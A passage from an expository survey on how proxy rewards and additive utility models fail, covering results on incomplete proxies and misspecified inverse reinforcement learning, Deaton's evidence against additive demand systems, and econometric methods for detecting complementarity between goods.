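The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to a given level or below, however low that level is. First, the lower limit on an omitted attribute must be low enough. Second, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some level, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can push to its maximum while utility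 keeps returning to at least that level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler condition that guarantees compactness. They define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal use of resources. The condition is that utility and resource use are both additive, the marginal use of resources stays above some positive number, and each attribute's sensitivity falls or stays level as the attribute grows, approaching zero in the limit. So omitting an attribute can do unlimited harm even when the attributes don't interact.

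In one illustration of the model, a recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises these two, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers measure.

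The best outcome is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that optimizes only two of them eventually raises each to about 7.1 and lets the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider several remedies:

- If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, a proxy that matches true utility on the remaining attributes can't mislead it. But doing this for a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.
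- If the robot wastes no resources, the designer can choose the attributes with the highest sensitivities and score them with the person's true utility, treating the rest as fixed. Small increases in the proxy then also increase true utility. If the designer keeps updating the proxy and the robot moves slowly enough, the improvements can continue until the highest sensitivities are equal.
- If the designer can do both, scoring only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step leads to the best possible state, provided that utility is concave and resource use is convex.

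Unless they assume that the robot wastes nothing, their worst-case advice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy.

### Missing attributes and wrong shapes

In the ten-unit problem, a proxy that ignores the second good makes the same choice as the linear one. Both put everything in the first good, and the person gets 14.4. To fix the proxy that ignores a good, the learner has to measure that good, whereas fixing the linear proxy takes data on a wider range of quantities and a model that can fit a curve.

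Getting the shape of the utility curves right can matter more than getting their weights right. Suppose a learner has the correct logarithmic curves but swaps the weights, scoring a split as 4·ln(1 + a) + 6·ln(1 + b). It chooses a = 3.8 and b = 6.2, for a true utility of about 17.3. The linear learner, whose weights are correct for amounts near zero, gets 14.4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover only proxies that omit attributes. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth objected in 2026 that a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be simpler than the person's utility, as an additive score is when goods interact. Cross and colleagues extended the model to such proxies and found a condition under which at least one proxy that responds to every attribute is still catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation lowers the person's expected utility to its lowest possible level.

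### Wrong models of behaviour

Most theory about errors in reward inference covers a different case, in which the learner can represent the true reward but is wrong about how people act on it.

The Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, tolerates some mistakes of this kind. Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that it still identifies the right optimal policies if people try every action sometimes and take the best ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, though, it can be wrong only about how noisy people's choices are. A learner that assumes people always act optimally doesn't tolerate these mistakes.

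In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the errors can be. They used a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank every policy the same way. A learner that is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

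Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also proved that, when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce a huge error in the reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity, they showed that

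expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour,

where c is a positive constant. The assumption roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases, such as short-sightedness, and with recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed behaviour from near-optimal play to an imitation of the players, the error in the inferred reward shrank. But they also found a simple navigation problem that violates their assumption. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear how often the assumption holds, and that the distance Hong and colleagues use to compare two rewards can be small even when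 those rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

None of these results covers a learner that assumes the wrong form of utility function. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, but they assume that the true reward is one of them. Hong and colleagues likewise assume that some setting of the learner's parameters is correct. If a person wants sugar only with coffee, no additive reward is correct, even if the learner's model of behaviour is accurate.

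### When additivity is good enough

An additive weight is correct for some decisions. If a shop must decide whether to include a good in every order without knowing which customers have the complement, it needs the good's average value, α + Γp. The weight stays correct as long as p, the share of customers who have the complement, doesn't change.

Linear scores also work well for small changes. In the ten-unit problem, a linear learner fitted at the equal split estimates marginal utilities of 1 for the first good and 0.67 for the second. If it moves a tenth of a unit to the first good, it predicts a gain of 0.033, and the true gain is 0.032. If it moves half a unit, it predicts 0.17, and the true gain is 0.13. If it moves all five units, it predicts a gain of 1.7, but the person loses 3.5.

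A developer could therefore refit the weights after every small move, and the split would approach 6.2 and 3.8. Refitting doesn't help if each move is large. Once everything was in the first good, the refitted weights would be higher for the second, so the learner would move everything there, and after the next refit it would move everything back. The person's utility would alternate between 14.4 and 9.6.

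Another advantage is that additive models need less data, because they have no interactions to estimate. Suppose people rate bundles with random noise of standard deviation 2, and that one good is present half the time and the other 10% of the time. Leaving out their interaction Γ adds 0.0225·Γ² to the average squared error, while estimating it from n ratings adds roughly 4/n. So the additive model, though wrong, predicts better with fewer than about 45 ratings if Γ = 2, or fewer than about 710 if Γ = 0.5.

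Linear models are also easier to analyse. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) calls linear rewards a tractable baseline and standard in the theory of learning from preferences. It suggests handling nonlinear rewards by adding a term for the approximation error. That error can be small for the situations in the data but large for the ones an optimiser chooses. Changes in prices and incomes can also put people in situations far from those in the data, and the economist Angus Deaton found that assuming additive utility distorted estimates of how households respond to such changes.

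## What did economists find when they tested additive utility on household spending?

Economists had a practical reason to assume additive utility, since they had many goods and few years of data. They describe demand with elasticities. A good's income elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when their income rises by 1%. Its own-price elasticity is the percentage change when its own price rises by 1%, and its cross-price elasticities are the percentage changes when the prices of other goods rise by 1%. With 37 goods, there are 37 income elasticities and 1,369 price elasticities to estimate, but 17 years of annual figures contain only 629 quantities.

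### Stone's linear expenditure system

The economist Richard Stone applied the linear expenditure system to British demand in 1954. It needs far fewer numbers, and its utility function is additive:

u = b₁·ln(q₁ − c₁) + b₂·ln(q₂ − c₂) + …

Here q is the quantity of a good, c is a committed amount that the household buys before anything else, and the b's are shares that add up to 1. Maximising this utility within a budget gives a simple rule for spending on each good:

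spending = price × c + b × (income − cost of all committed amounts).

Suppose a household has $100 a week and its committed amounts are $40 of food and $10 of travel. If b is 0.3 for food and 0.7 for travel, the household divides the other $50 into $15 and $35, so it spends $55 on food and $45 on travel. With 37 goods, the system has 37 committed amounts and 36 free shares, and these 73 numbers determine all 1,406 elasticities.

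By the early 1970s, additive systems like this were standard tools. Deaton (1974), in *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences*, granted that they had enormous practical advantages but argued that their drawbacks outweighed these advantages.

### Why one curve fixes two responses

Deaton's argument starts from how a household divides its budget. It buys each good up to the point where another dollar spent on it adds as much utility as another dollar spent on anything else. So for every good i that it buys,

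vᵢ′(qᵢ) = λ·pᵢ,

where vᵢ′ is the good's marginal utility, pᵢ is its price and λ is the utility of an extra dollar. Under additive utility, the left side depends only on the quantity of good i. Let sᵢ be the percentage change in that marginal utility when the quantity rises by 1%. It is negative if the good has diminishing returns.

1. Suppose income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. The utility of an extra dollar changes by some percentage ω (omega), which is normally negative. Every good's marginal utility must then change by the same ω percent. If eᵢ is the income elasticity of good i, its quantity changes by eᵢ percent, so sᵢ·eᵢ = ω.
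2. Now suppose only the price of good i rises by 1%. Its marginal utility must rise by 1%, plus any change in λ. If the good takes up a small part of the budget, λ hardly moves. If eᵢᵢ is the own-price elasticity, then sᵢ·eᵢᵢ ≈ 1.
3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives eᵢᵢ ≈ eᵢ/ω.

Because ω is the same for every good, own-price elasticities are roughly proportional to income elasticities. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed this relationship in 1910, and Deaton calls it Pigou's Law. The usual estimate of ω from additive models was about −2, which makes each good's own-price elasticity about minus half its income elasticity.

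The exact formula adds a correction for the good's share of the budget, wᵢ:

eᵢᵢ = eᵢ/ω − wᵢ·eᵢ·(1 + eᵢ/ω).

With ω = −2, goods with income elasticities of 0.4, 1 and 2 have own-price elasticities of about −0.21, −0.51 and −1.00 if each takes a thirty-seventh of the budget. If each takes an eighth, the figures are −0.24, −0.56 and −1.00. So the rule is a close approximation even for broad categories of spending.

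This result also avoids the relabelling problem that Hicks and Allen raised. Replacing utility with an increasing function of it multiplies every good's marginal utility by the same factor, so the steps above still work. If the proportionality fails for a household, no relabelling of its utility is additive.

There is little reason to expect additive utility to hold. If a brand of tea has a near-identical rival, people may buy only 0.3% more of it when their incomes rise by 1%, but 3% less when its price rises by 1%, because they switch to the rival. An additive model with ω = −2 would predict a fall of about 0.15% for the same price rise. The model leaves out substitution between the two brands, which is the main reason demand for either one is sensitive to its own price.

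Some economists used a different kind of additivity, in which utility is a sum of functions of income divided by each price. Deaton showed that this has a similar flaw. It makes the sum of a good's own-price and income elasticities roughly the same for all goods, whereas ordinary additivity makes their ratio roughly the same.

### The test on British spending

Deaton used data on purchases of 37 non-durable goods in the United Kingdom from 1954 to 1970. He also combined the goods into eight broad groups, because the proportionality is only approximate for goods that take up much of the budget.

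Deaton first estimated the elasticities without assuming additivity. For each good, he regressed the logarithm of quantity on the logarithms of real income and the good's price relative to a general price index, and he let both responses drift over time. He then plotted the own-price elasticities for 1963 against the income elasticities. Under Pigou's Law, the points should lie near a downward-sloping line through the origin, because goods with higher income elasticities should have more negative price elasticities. The points did not lie near any line, and the correlation was positive. The eight groups fitted no better than the 37 goods. When he imposed proportionality between the two elasticities on the regressions, trying several values of the ratio, statistical tests rejected it for a substantial number of goods.

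Next he fitted the linear expenditure system to the same data and plotted its elasticities the same way. This time the points lay very close to a straight line, both for the 37 goods and for the eight groups. The pattern came from the model, since it was absent when he analyzed the same data with a method that didn't impose it.

Deaton warned against putting too much weight on the first set of estimates because the regressions were crude. With only 17 annual observations per good, some of the scatter must be noise. But he had other evidence from a separate study of long-run British data, where he used a model that kept additivity's restrictions on how goods substitute for one another but dropped the link between price and income elasticities. The data rejected both the link and the remaining restrictions.

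Another limitation is that the figures are national totals. If every household had additive utility but ω differed between households, the totals could violate Pigou's Law even though no household did. The test is therefore stronger evidence against additive models of national demand than against additive preferences in individuals.

### Rail travel and the Giffen goods

Assuming additive utility does the most damage when a good's price and people's incomes push demand in opposite directions for years. In Deaton's example, British rail fares rose relative to other prices, and people travelled less by train even though their real incomes were growing. A modest positive income elasticity and a high sensitivity to price would easily explain this.

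An additive model can't use that explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real incomes grow by 2% a year and relative fares by 3%, and that the true elasticities are 0.5 for income and −1 for price. Rail travel then changes by 1% − 3% = −2% a year. In an additive model with ω = −2, the price elasticity must be about minus half the income elasticity e, so the yearly change is

2e − 3·(e/2) = e/2.

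To match a fall of 2% a year, e has to be −4, which makes the price elasticity +2. The fitted model thus makes rail travel both an inferior good (people buy less of it as they grow richer) and a Giffen good (people buy more of it when its price rises). The model follows the long-run trend, but it predicts the wrong direction for the effect of every short-run price change. If the railway cut fares by 10%, travel would rise by about 10%, whereas the model would predict a fall of about 20%.

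Deaton considered this the worst kind of behaviour for an additive model to handle, but when he fitted the linear expenditure system to the 37 goods, almost a quarter came out as inferior Giffen goods. Combining goods into broad groups reduced the number of extreme cases but didn't remove their cause.

An economist could prevent such results by restricting the parameters, for example by requiring every b in Stone's system to be positive. Deaton said in a footnote that this only hides the difficulty and makes the fit "impossibly bad". If rail travel can't be inferior, the model above can't match its decline.

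Earlier economists had also rejected additivity, but they mostly took this to mean that it failed to capture how the price of one good affects demand for another. Deaton thought a failure of that kind would be tolerable, because cross-price effects are usually small and very hard to measure. But additivity also distorts own-price and income elasticities, which are what people most want from a demand study.

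A reward learner that fits a separate curve to each good would have the same problem if it learned from purchases. Suppose its data come from a household whose income rose while prices stayed the same. The curves fitted to the household's response to income would also determine how the learner predicts its response to a price change, although the data contain no price changes. For the brand of tea with a close rival, the predicted response would be far too small.

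### What replaced additive systems

Deaton saw the most promise in models that describe demand flexibly without starting from a particular utility function. One was the Rotterdam model, which relates the change in each good's quantity, weighted by its budget share, to changes in real income and all prices. It has a separate coefficient for each pair of goods. Deaton acknowledged that the model is strictly inconsistent with utility maximisation, but economists can still use restrictions from the theory to make its estimates more precise.

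In 1980, Deaton and John Muellbauer proposed the Almost Ideal Demand System, which is based on the theory of consumer choice. It models each good's share of the budget as a function of the logarithms of all prices and of real spending. Later researchers also used flexible utility functions, such as the translog and the quadratic, which can approximate any smooth utility function near a given point.

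These models need many more parameters. The counts below are for models in which budget shares add up to 1, changing all prices and incomes in the same proportion has no effect, and the compensated effect of one good's price on demand for another is the same in both directions. They leave out a constant in the Almost Ideal system that researchers often fix in advance.

| Model | Free parameters, 8 goods | Free parameters, 37 goods |
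|---|---|---|
| Linear expenditure system | 15 | 73 |
| Rotterdam model | 35 | 702 |
| Almost Ideal Demand System | 42 | 738 |

The flexible models are practical to estimate with eight goods, but with 37 they have more parameters than Deaton's data had quantities. So they usually cover a few broad categories of spending, even though many of the strongest interactions are between narrow ones, such as two brands of tea.

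Brown and Heien's S-branch utility tree (1972) was a compromise. It sorts goods into groups and allows goods within a group to interact, but utility is still additive across groups. Deaton found that proportionality then holds within each group, with a different ratio for each one. He expected the model to fit better than Stone's system but thought the new restrictions just as implausible. The model also allows complements within a group only if all the goods in it are complements of one another. In a group of coffee, tea and sugar, for example, sugar could not complement both drinks if the drinks were substitutes for each other.

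### Estimating diminishing returns from quantities

The Almost Ideal system assumes that everyone buys something in every category. That is reasonable for national totals but not for a single household, which may own no van and take no flights. Transport researchers have developed a family of models for such household data that use the amounts people choose to estimate diminishing returns.

Bhat, in *The Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value (MDCEV) Model*, gives the utility of a bundle as a sum over goods k:

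U = Σ (γₖ/αₖ)·ψₖ·[(xₖ/γₖ + 1)^αₖ − 1].

Here xₖ is the quantity of good k, and γ is unrelated to the discount factor or to the interaction term Γ. The formula is easier to read through the marginal utility:

ψₖ·(xₖ/γₖ + 1)^(αₖ − 1).

When a person has none of a good, its marginal utility equals ψ (psi), the baseline. A person is more likely to buy a good with a higher baseline relative to its price. The other two parameters, α and γ, control how fast marginal utility falls. If α = 1, it never falls, so utility is linear. As α drops below 1, marginal utility falls faster. A larger γ slows the decline, and keeping γ above zero also allows a person to buy none of a good.

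Bhat calls α and γ satiation parameters, using "satiation" to mean declining marginal utility. Marginal utility never becomes negative in this model, so a fifth coffee may add almost no utility but can't reduce it.

As α approaches zero, the formula becomes logarithmic:

U = Σ γₖ·ψₖ·ln(xₖ/γₖ + 1),

and the marginal utility is ψ/(x/γ + 1). With a baseline of 1, it falls as follows:

| Units already consumed | Marginal utility, γ = 1 | Marginal utility, γ = 5 |
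|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

In this form, marginal utility has halved by the time the person has γ units.

An analyst can infer these curves from quantities because people stop buying different goods at different points. Suppose good A has a baseline of 1 and γ = 1, good B has a baseline of 0.5 and γ = 5, and both cost $1. Someone with $1 buys only A, because A's marginal utility stays above B's baseline until the dollar is spent. Someone with $8 buys three units of A and five of B, where both have a marginal utility of 0.25. This person buys more of B even though A has the higher baseline, and an analyst who recorded only which goods people bought would miss that.

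To estimate the model, Bhat lets each baseline depend on characteristics of the household and the good, plus a random term. Marginal utility per dollar must be the same for every good a household buys, and lower for the first unit of any good it doesn't buy. If the random terms follow a bell-shaped distribution called the extreme value distribution, these conditions give an exact formula for the probability of each observed bundle. When each person buys only one good and returns don't diminish, the formula reduces to the logit model.

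Researchers cannot estimate α and γ separately from the data. For example, the curve for α = 0.7 and γ = 2 is almost the same over 400 units as the curve for α = 0.745 and γ = 1. Researchers therefore fix one parameter and estimate the other.

Bhat used the model to study how 3,500 vehicle-owning households in the San Francisco Bay Area divided their annual mileage among five types of vehicle. With γ fixed at 1, the estimates of α were 0.62 for cars, 0.80 for pickup trucks, 0.81 for vans, 0.88 for minivans and 0.89 for sports utility vehicles. Their exact size depends on an arbitrary choice about the scale of the random terms, but they would be below 1 whatever scale was chosen. Even the least precise estimate, for vans, is about four standard errors below 1, which is strong evidence against linear utility.

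A second application models how 2,000 adults in the same region spent a weekend day. In the logarithmic version, γ was about 30 minutes for shopping, 40 for meals out, 98 for socialising and 118 for relaxing at home. It was highest, at about 210 minutes, for recreation at home, such as television and hobbies. If taken literally, this means the value of another minute halves after half an hour of shopping but only after three and a half hours of recreation at home. Bhat made up the prices of these activities to demonstrate how the method handles them, so the figures are more useful as a guide to interpreting the model than as evidence of what people prefer.

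The model can predict quantities well and still fail to predict which goods people choose. Bhat, in *A New Flexible Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value (MDCEV) Choice Model*, traces this to the use of one baseline for both whether a person buys a good and how much they buy. But someone may buy only a little of a premium brand for its image, or a small pot of an unusual yoghurt for a change. He gave each good a separate baseline for each decision, which improved predictions of both in a study of time use.

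### Allowing goods to interact

Both of these models are still additive, which makes every pair of goods substitutes under the definition based on compensated price changes. Suppose the price of tea rises and a person receives just enough extra income to stay as well off as before. They drink less tea, so they must have more of something else. The other goods' prices haven't changed, and each one's marginal utility depends only on its own quantity, so the quantities of all the other goods the person buys must rise together. Even someone who takes sugar only in tea would consume more sugar.

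The logarithmic version is also Stone's linear expenditure system in another form. Stone's committed amount c becomes −γ, and his b becomes γ·ψ, apart from a common scale. The proportionality that Deaton criticised therefore still holds approximately for each good that a household buys, if the good takes up a small part of its budget. Because ψ must be positive and α can't exceed 1, no good can be inferior, the kind of restriction Deaton's footnote warned about. Household characteristics in the baselines can explain some of the variation that prices and incomes don't, but they don't remove the link between price and income responses.

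Bhat, Castro and Pinjari (2015), in *Allowing for Complementarity and Rich Substitution Patterns in Multiple Discrete-Continuous Models*, relaxed the assumption by adding a term for each pair of goods. Writing Lₖ for ln(xₖ/γₖ + 1), the logarithmic version becomes

U = Σ γₖ·ψₖ·Lₖ + Σ θₖₘ·γₖ·γₘ·Lₖ·Lₘ,

where the second sum counts each pair once. A positive θ (theta) makes two goods complements in utility, and a negative θ makes them substitutes. If both goods have γ = 1, then Γ for one unit of each is θ·(ln 2)², or about 0.48θ.

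Having one good now changes the baseline of the other. Suppose both goods have ψ = 1 and γ = 1, and a person has three units of the second. The marginal utility of the first unit of the first good would otherwise be 1, but it rises to about 1.69 if θ = 0.5 and falls to about 0.31 if θ = −0.5. If θ = −1, it falls to about −0.39, which violates the model's requirement that marginal utility stay positive.

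Bhat and colleagues started from an earlier model by Vásquez-Lavín and Hanemann that also let each good interact with itself. They removed these self-interaction terms, partly because the terms could make utility peak and then fall as a person consumed more of a good. Such a peak looks like an error to someone studying annual spending on petrol, but it is what satiation means for coffee, and the revised model can't represent it. Purchase data provide little evidence about utility past the peak, since people who have had enough of something can usually stop buying it.

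Economists tested the extension on the 2002 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, using 3,600 households for estimation and 500 for validation. The model divided spending among six transport categories and everything else. Its first version kept interactions for seven of the 15 possible pairs of transport categories. In the estimates, petrol, insurance and maintenance were complements, as were air travel and public transport, perhaps because people take trains and buses to and from airports. Petrol and air travel were substitutes, which makes sense for long trips.

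The interactions improved the fit, raising the log-likelihood from −37,045 to −36,645. Log-likelihood is higher when a model gives more probability to what people actually did, and this gain amounts to about a 12% increase in the likelihood of a typical household's spending. The non-additive models also did better than their additive counterparts on the 500 households held back. However, the form of the random terms mattered more than the interactions. An additive model with normally distributed random terms reached −35,269, a gain more than four times as large. Adding interactions to that model raised the log-likelihood to −35,086.

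This is household-level evidence against additivity, which Deaton's national totals could not provide, but it is less reliable as a guide to which goods are complements. In one version of the model, vehicle purchases and public transport were complements, while in another, with different assumptions about the random terms, they were strong substitutes. Pellegrini, Saxena and colleagues (2019), in *Alternative non-additively separable utility functions for random utility maximization-based multiple discrete continuous*, fitted three formulas for the interactions to data from the same survey. They estimated two interactions with each formula, both involving vehicle purchases. Each interaction was positive under at least one formula and negative under another, and every estimate was statistically significant.

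Additive models remain common. Palma and Hess (2022), in *Extending the Multiple Discrete Continuous (MDC) modelling framework to consider complementarity, substitution*, noted that models of this kind usually omit complementarity. Even when interaction terms are added, a positive estimate may not mean that two goods are complements, because households that drive a lot will spend more on both petrol and maintenance even if neither makes the other more valuable.

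## What data can tell complements from tastes that merely go together?

Purchase records alone can't establish that two goods are complements, because some people may like both independently. A more basic problem is that even a perfect ranking of one person's preferences gives only the order of the options, not how much more the person values one than another.

### A ranking of four bundles leaves Γ open

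The ranking "both, then A, then B, then neither" fits a positive, zero or negative Γ, as squaring and cubing the scores for coffee and tea showed. Asking the person to rank the four bundles therefore can't determine the sign of Γ. We also need to know how much better each bundle is than the next. We can get this from lotteries, prices or an assumption about noise.

A single choice between two lotteries is enough. One is a coin toss between getting both goods and getting neither, and the other is a coin toss between A and B. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the first if u(both) + u(neither) is larger than u(A) + u(B), which means Γ is positive. But utilities measured this way also reflect the person's attitude to risk. Someone who would rather have $10 for certain than an even chance of $20 has a negative Γ for two $10 notes, although few people would call the notes substitutes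 for that reason.

With prices, Γ can be measured in money. If someone would pay at most $4 for a coffee, $3 for a tea and $5 for both, Γ is −$2. This works when a dollar is worth about the same to the person before and after the purchase, which is more plausible for drinks than for houses.

Reward learners usually have neither lotteries nor prices, so they depend on the noise in people's choices. Suppose people choose A over nothing 80% of the time, B over nothing 80% of the time, and both over nothing 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns these rates into scores of 1.39, 1.39 and 2.94, so Γ is about +0.17 and the goods are complements. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, the same choices give scores of 0.84, 0.84 and 1.64, so Γ is about −0.04 and the goods are substitutes.

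### What a larger ranking can show

When each good comes in three or more amounts, a ranking can contradict additive utility without any scale. Suppose a café customer has these preferences:

- one slice of cake with no coffee over one coffee with no cake
- one coffee with two slices over two coffees with one slice
- two coffees with no cake over two slices with no coffee.

If utility were f(coffee) + g(cake), the first preference would mean that f(0) + g(1) > f(1) + g(0), and the second that f(1) + g(2) > f(2) + g(1). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling f(1) and g(1) from both sides gives

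f(0) + g(2) > f(2) + g(0).

So the customer should prefer two slices to two coffees, which contradicts the third preference. The customer may find a second slice too dry without a drink.

In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey made this condition, known as double cancellation, an axiom of their theory of how to measure quantities from rankings. The condition depends only on the order of the bundles, so if a ranking violates it, no relabelling of utility will make an additive model fit. Larger sets of bundles allow longer chains of the same kind.

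But we can't tell from a failure whether the goods are complements or substitutes, at least for someone who always prefers more. Chambers and Echenique's result means that some relabelling leaves no Γ negative. We can also make every Γ negative by listing all the bundles from worst to best and numbering them so that each step up the list is half as large as the one before. The café customer's ranking rules out a Γ of zero everywhere, but it is consistent with either sign.

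### Two explanations for the same readers

Suppose we do have a scale, but our data come from many people with different tastes. On a given day, 41% of people read both the print and online editions of a newspaper, 9% read only print, 9% read only online, and 41% read neither.

One explanation is shared taste, with neither edition affecting the appeal of the other. If half the population are news fans who read each edition on 90% of days, and the other half read each on 10% of days, the share reading both is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41%, and the other shares match too.

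Another explanation is that everyone is alike and the editions are strong complements. A logit model of the four options fits the shares exactly with a Γ of about 3.

The two explanations imply different levels of print readership if the online edition closed. Readership would stay at 50% of people if the cause is shared taste, but the logit model predicts that it would fall to 18% if the cause is complementarity.

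### The *Washington Post* and its website

Gentzkow faced this problem in a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington DC area between 2000 and 2003. Respondents reported which newspapers they had read in the last 24 hours and in the last five weekdays. About 59% of those who had read the *Washington Post*'s website in the last 24 hours had also read the print edition, compared with 40% of everyone else.

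The simplest version of the model has two goods. A person's utility from each good is its average appeal, minus a loss that grows with its price, plus a personal taste that the researcher can't observe. Having both gives the sum of the two utilities plus Γ. The personal tastes follow a normal distribution and may be correlated between the two goods.

The data consist of three numbers, the shares of people who choose only A, only B and both. The model has five unknowns: the two average appeals, the effect of price, Γ and the correlation between tastes. Even if the effect of price were known, four unknowns would remain, one more than the data can determine. A large share choosing both could come from a high Γ or a high correlation. Gentzkow notes that near-perfect substitutes with strongly correlated tastes could fit the same data as near-perfect complements with strongly opposed tastes.

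#### Variables that shift only one good

The first method is to find something that makes one good more attractive without directly affecting the other. Gentzkow used four such variables: Internet access at work, Internet use for work, Internet use for education, and a fast connection at home. People with easier access to the website should read more print if the two editions are complements, and the same amount if shared taste is the whole explanation.

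In an ordinary regression that controlled for age, education, income and other traits, people who read the website were 4.6 percentage points more likely to read print in the same five weekdays. Gentzkow then used only the part of website reading that the four access variables predicted. In the resulting estimate, website readers were 41 points less likely to read print, though Gentzkow warned against taking the exact size literally.

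This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned Internet access at random. People who enjoy reading may be more likely to get office jobs, for example. To check for this, Gentzkow added detailed controls for industry and occupation, and the estimate moved further from zero, to −46 points. That makes a hidden link between jobs and a taste for print less likely but doesn't rule it out.

#### Watching the same person more than once

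The second remedy uses repeated choices by the same person. Someone for whom the editions are complements tends to read both on some days and neither on others. A news fan who treats them as substitutes also reads each edition often, but tends to read them on different days.

In the invented example, if shared taste explains why people read both editions, someone who read both yesterday has an 80% chance of reading both today, because that person is almost certainly a news fan. If everyone is alike, the chance is still 41%.

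Gentzkow's survey had this information only in limited form, because it recorded one day and a five-day summary. The full model gave each person a fixed taste for each paper and let those tastes be correlated. It also allowed for days when major news makes every paper more attractive. On such days people are more likely to read both editions, as they would be if the editions were complements, so repeated choices alone can't separate the two explanations. The access variables, such as having the Internet at work, can separate them, because they should not affect print reading if big news is the only reason people read both.

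#### How the answer changed

Gentzkow estimated what adding the website did to the print edition under three versions of the model:

| Differences between people in the model | Change in print readers per day | Change in print profits per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | +51,897 | +$10.6 million |
| Observed traits only | +25,655 | +$5.2 million |
| Observed traits and unobserved tastes | −26,822 | −$5.5 million |

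Controlling for observed traits halved the apparent benefit, but the editions still looked like complements. They came out as substitutes only in the model with unobserved tastes, where Γ was −1.29 (standard error 0.23). A learner that adjusts for its users' age, income and education could therefore still get the sign of Γ wrong.

The substitution was modest, as the lost readers were about 1.5% of the print edition's daily audience of 1.8 million. The model predicts that if the website closed, 27% of people who read only the website would switch to print alone and 69% would read none of the papers in the study.

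The dollar figures depend on more assumptions than the sign. The website was free and the print price had hardly changed, so prices varied too little to estimate how much readers care about money. Gentzkow assumed that the *Post* had set its print price to maximise profit, and worked out how price-sensitive readers must be for that to be true. The estimated benefit of the website to readers, $45 million a year, also depends on the assumed distribution of the noise.

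Gentzkow's estimate is also specific to the other news sources available at the time. Suppose watching CNN makes people want the print edition more and the website less, while the two editions have no direct effect on each other. Survey data that left out CNN would show few people reading both editions, so the editions would look like strong substitutes. Gentzkow argues that this would be the correct answer for a publisher setting prices, because raising the price of print would move some people from print and CNN to the website. But the answer would change if CNN closed.

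### Thousands of goods at once

Gentzkow's model covered three newspapers. *SHOPPER* (Ruiz, Athey and Blei, 2017) applied similar ideas to a grocery store with 5,590 items. These form about 15.6 million pairs, too many to estimate a separate Γ for each.

SHOPPER treats a shopping trip as a series of choices that ends when the customer checks out. At each step, item c gets a score:

score(c) = ψ(c) + ρ(c) · (average of α over the items already in the basket).

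The logit formula then turns the scores of the items not yet in the basket into the chance that the customer picks each one next. The term ψ(c) combines the item's popularity, the customer's tastes, the time of year and the item's price relative to its average. The model also learns two lists of numbers for each item. The list α describes the item's attributes, and ρ describes which attributes in the basket make the item more attractive. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

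If ρ(taco seasoning) · α(taco shells) is positive, having shells in the basket makes seasoning more likely. With 100 numbers in each list, the model needs about 1.1 million numbers to describe every pair. A drawback of this design is that shells can affect seasoning differently from how seasoning affects shells, whereas a true Γ is the same in both directions. Ruiz and colleagues average the two effects to measure how complementary a pair is.

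#### How prices help

Price changes can separate complements from goods that merely suit the same customers, provided that the prices don't change for reasons connected with demand. Parents often buy baby formula and nappies together, but they still need nappies when the price of formula rises. A higher price for taco shells, however, should also reduce purchases of taco seasoning. Shops may discount sweets just before Halloween, when people would buy more anyway, so SHOPPER includes an effect for each week of the year.

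A customer who chose one item at a time without planning would still buy seasoning when shells were expensive. Ruiz and colleagues therefore added a version in which the customer considers the best next item before choosing the current one. They tested it on simulated shoppers who bought taco shells and seasoning only as a pair. On a trip when shells were expensive, the version without planning gave seasoning a 17% chance of being the first item in the basket, compared with 6% for the version with planning.

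#### Results on real baskets

The real data covered 570,878 baskets from 3,206 customers over 97 weeks. To compare SHOPPER with other models, Ruiz and colleagues grouped the items into 374 categories and predicted each purchase in the last two months from the rest of its basket. On average (a geometric mean), SHOPPER assigned about 21% more probability to the item the customer had actually bought than the best of the other models, which included customers' tastes but not interactions between items.

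SHOPPER's lead over the rival model grew to about 52% for items priced more than 15% above or below their monthly average. This is a better test of whether a model can predict the effects of a price change, but the rival model didn't use prices. A version of SHOPPER without prices or seasons was still about 27% ahead.

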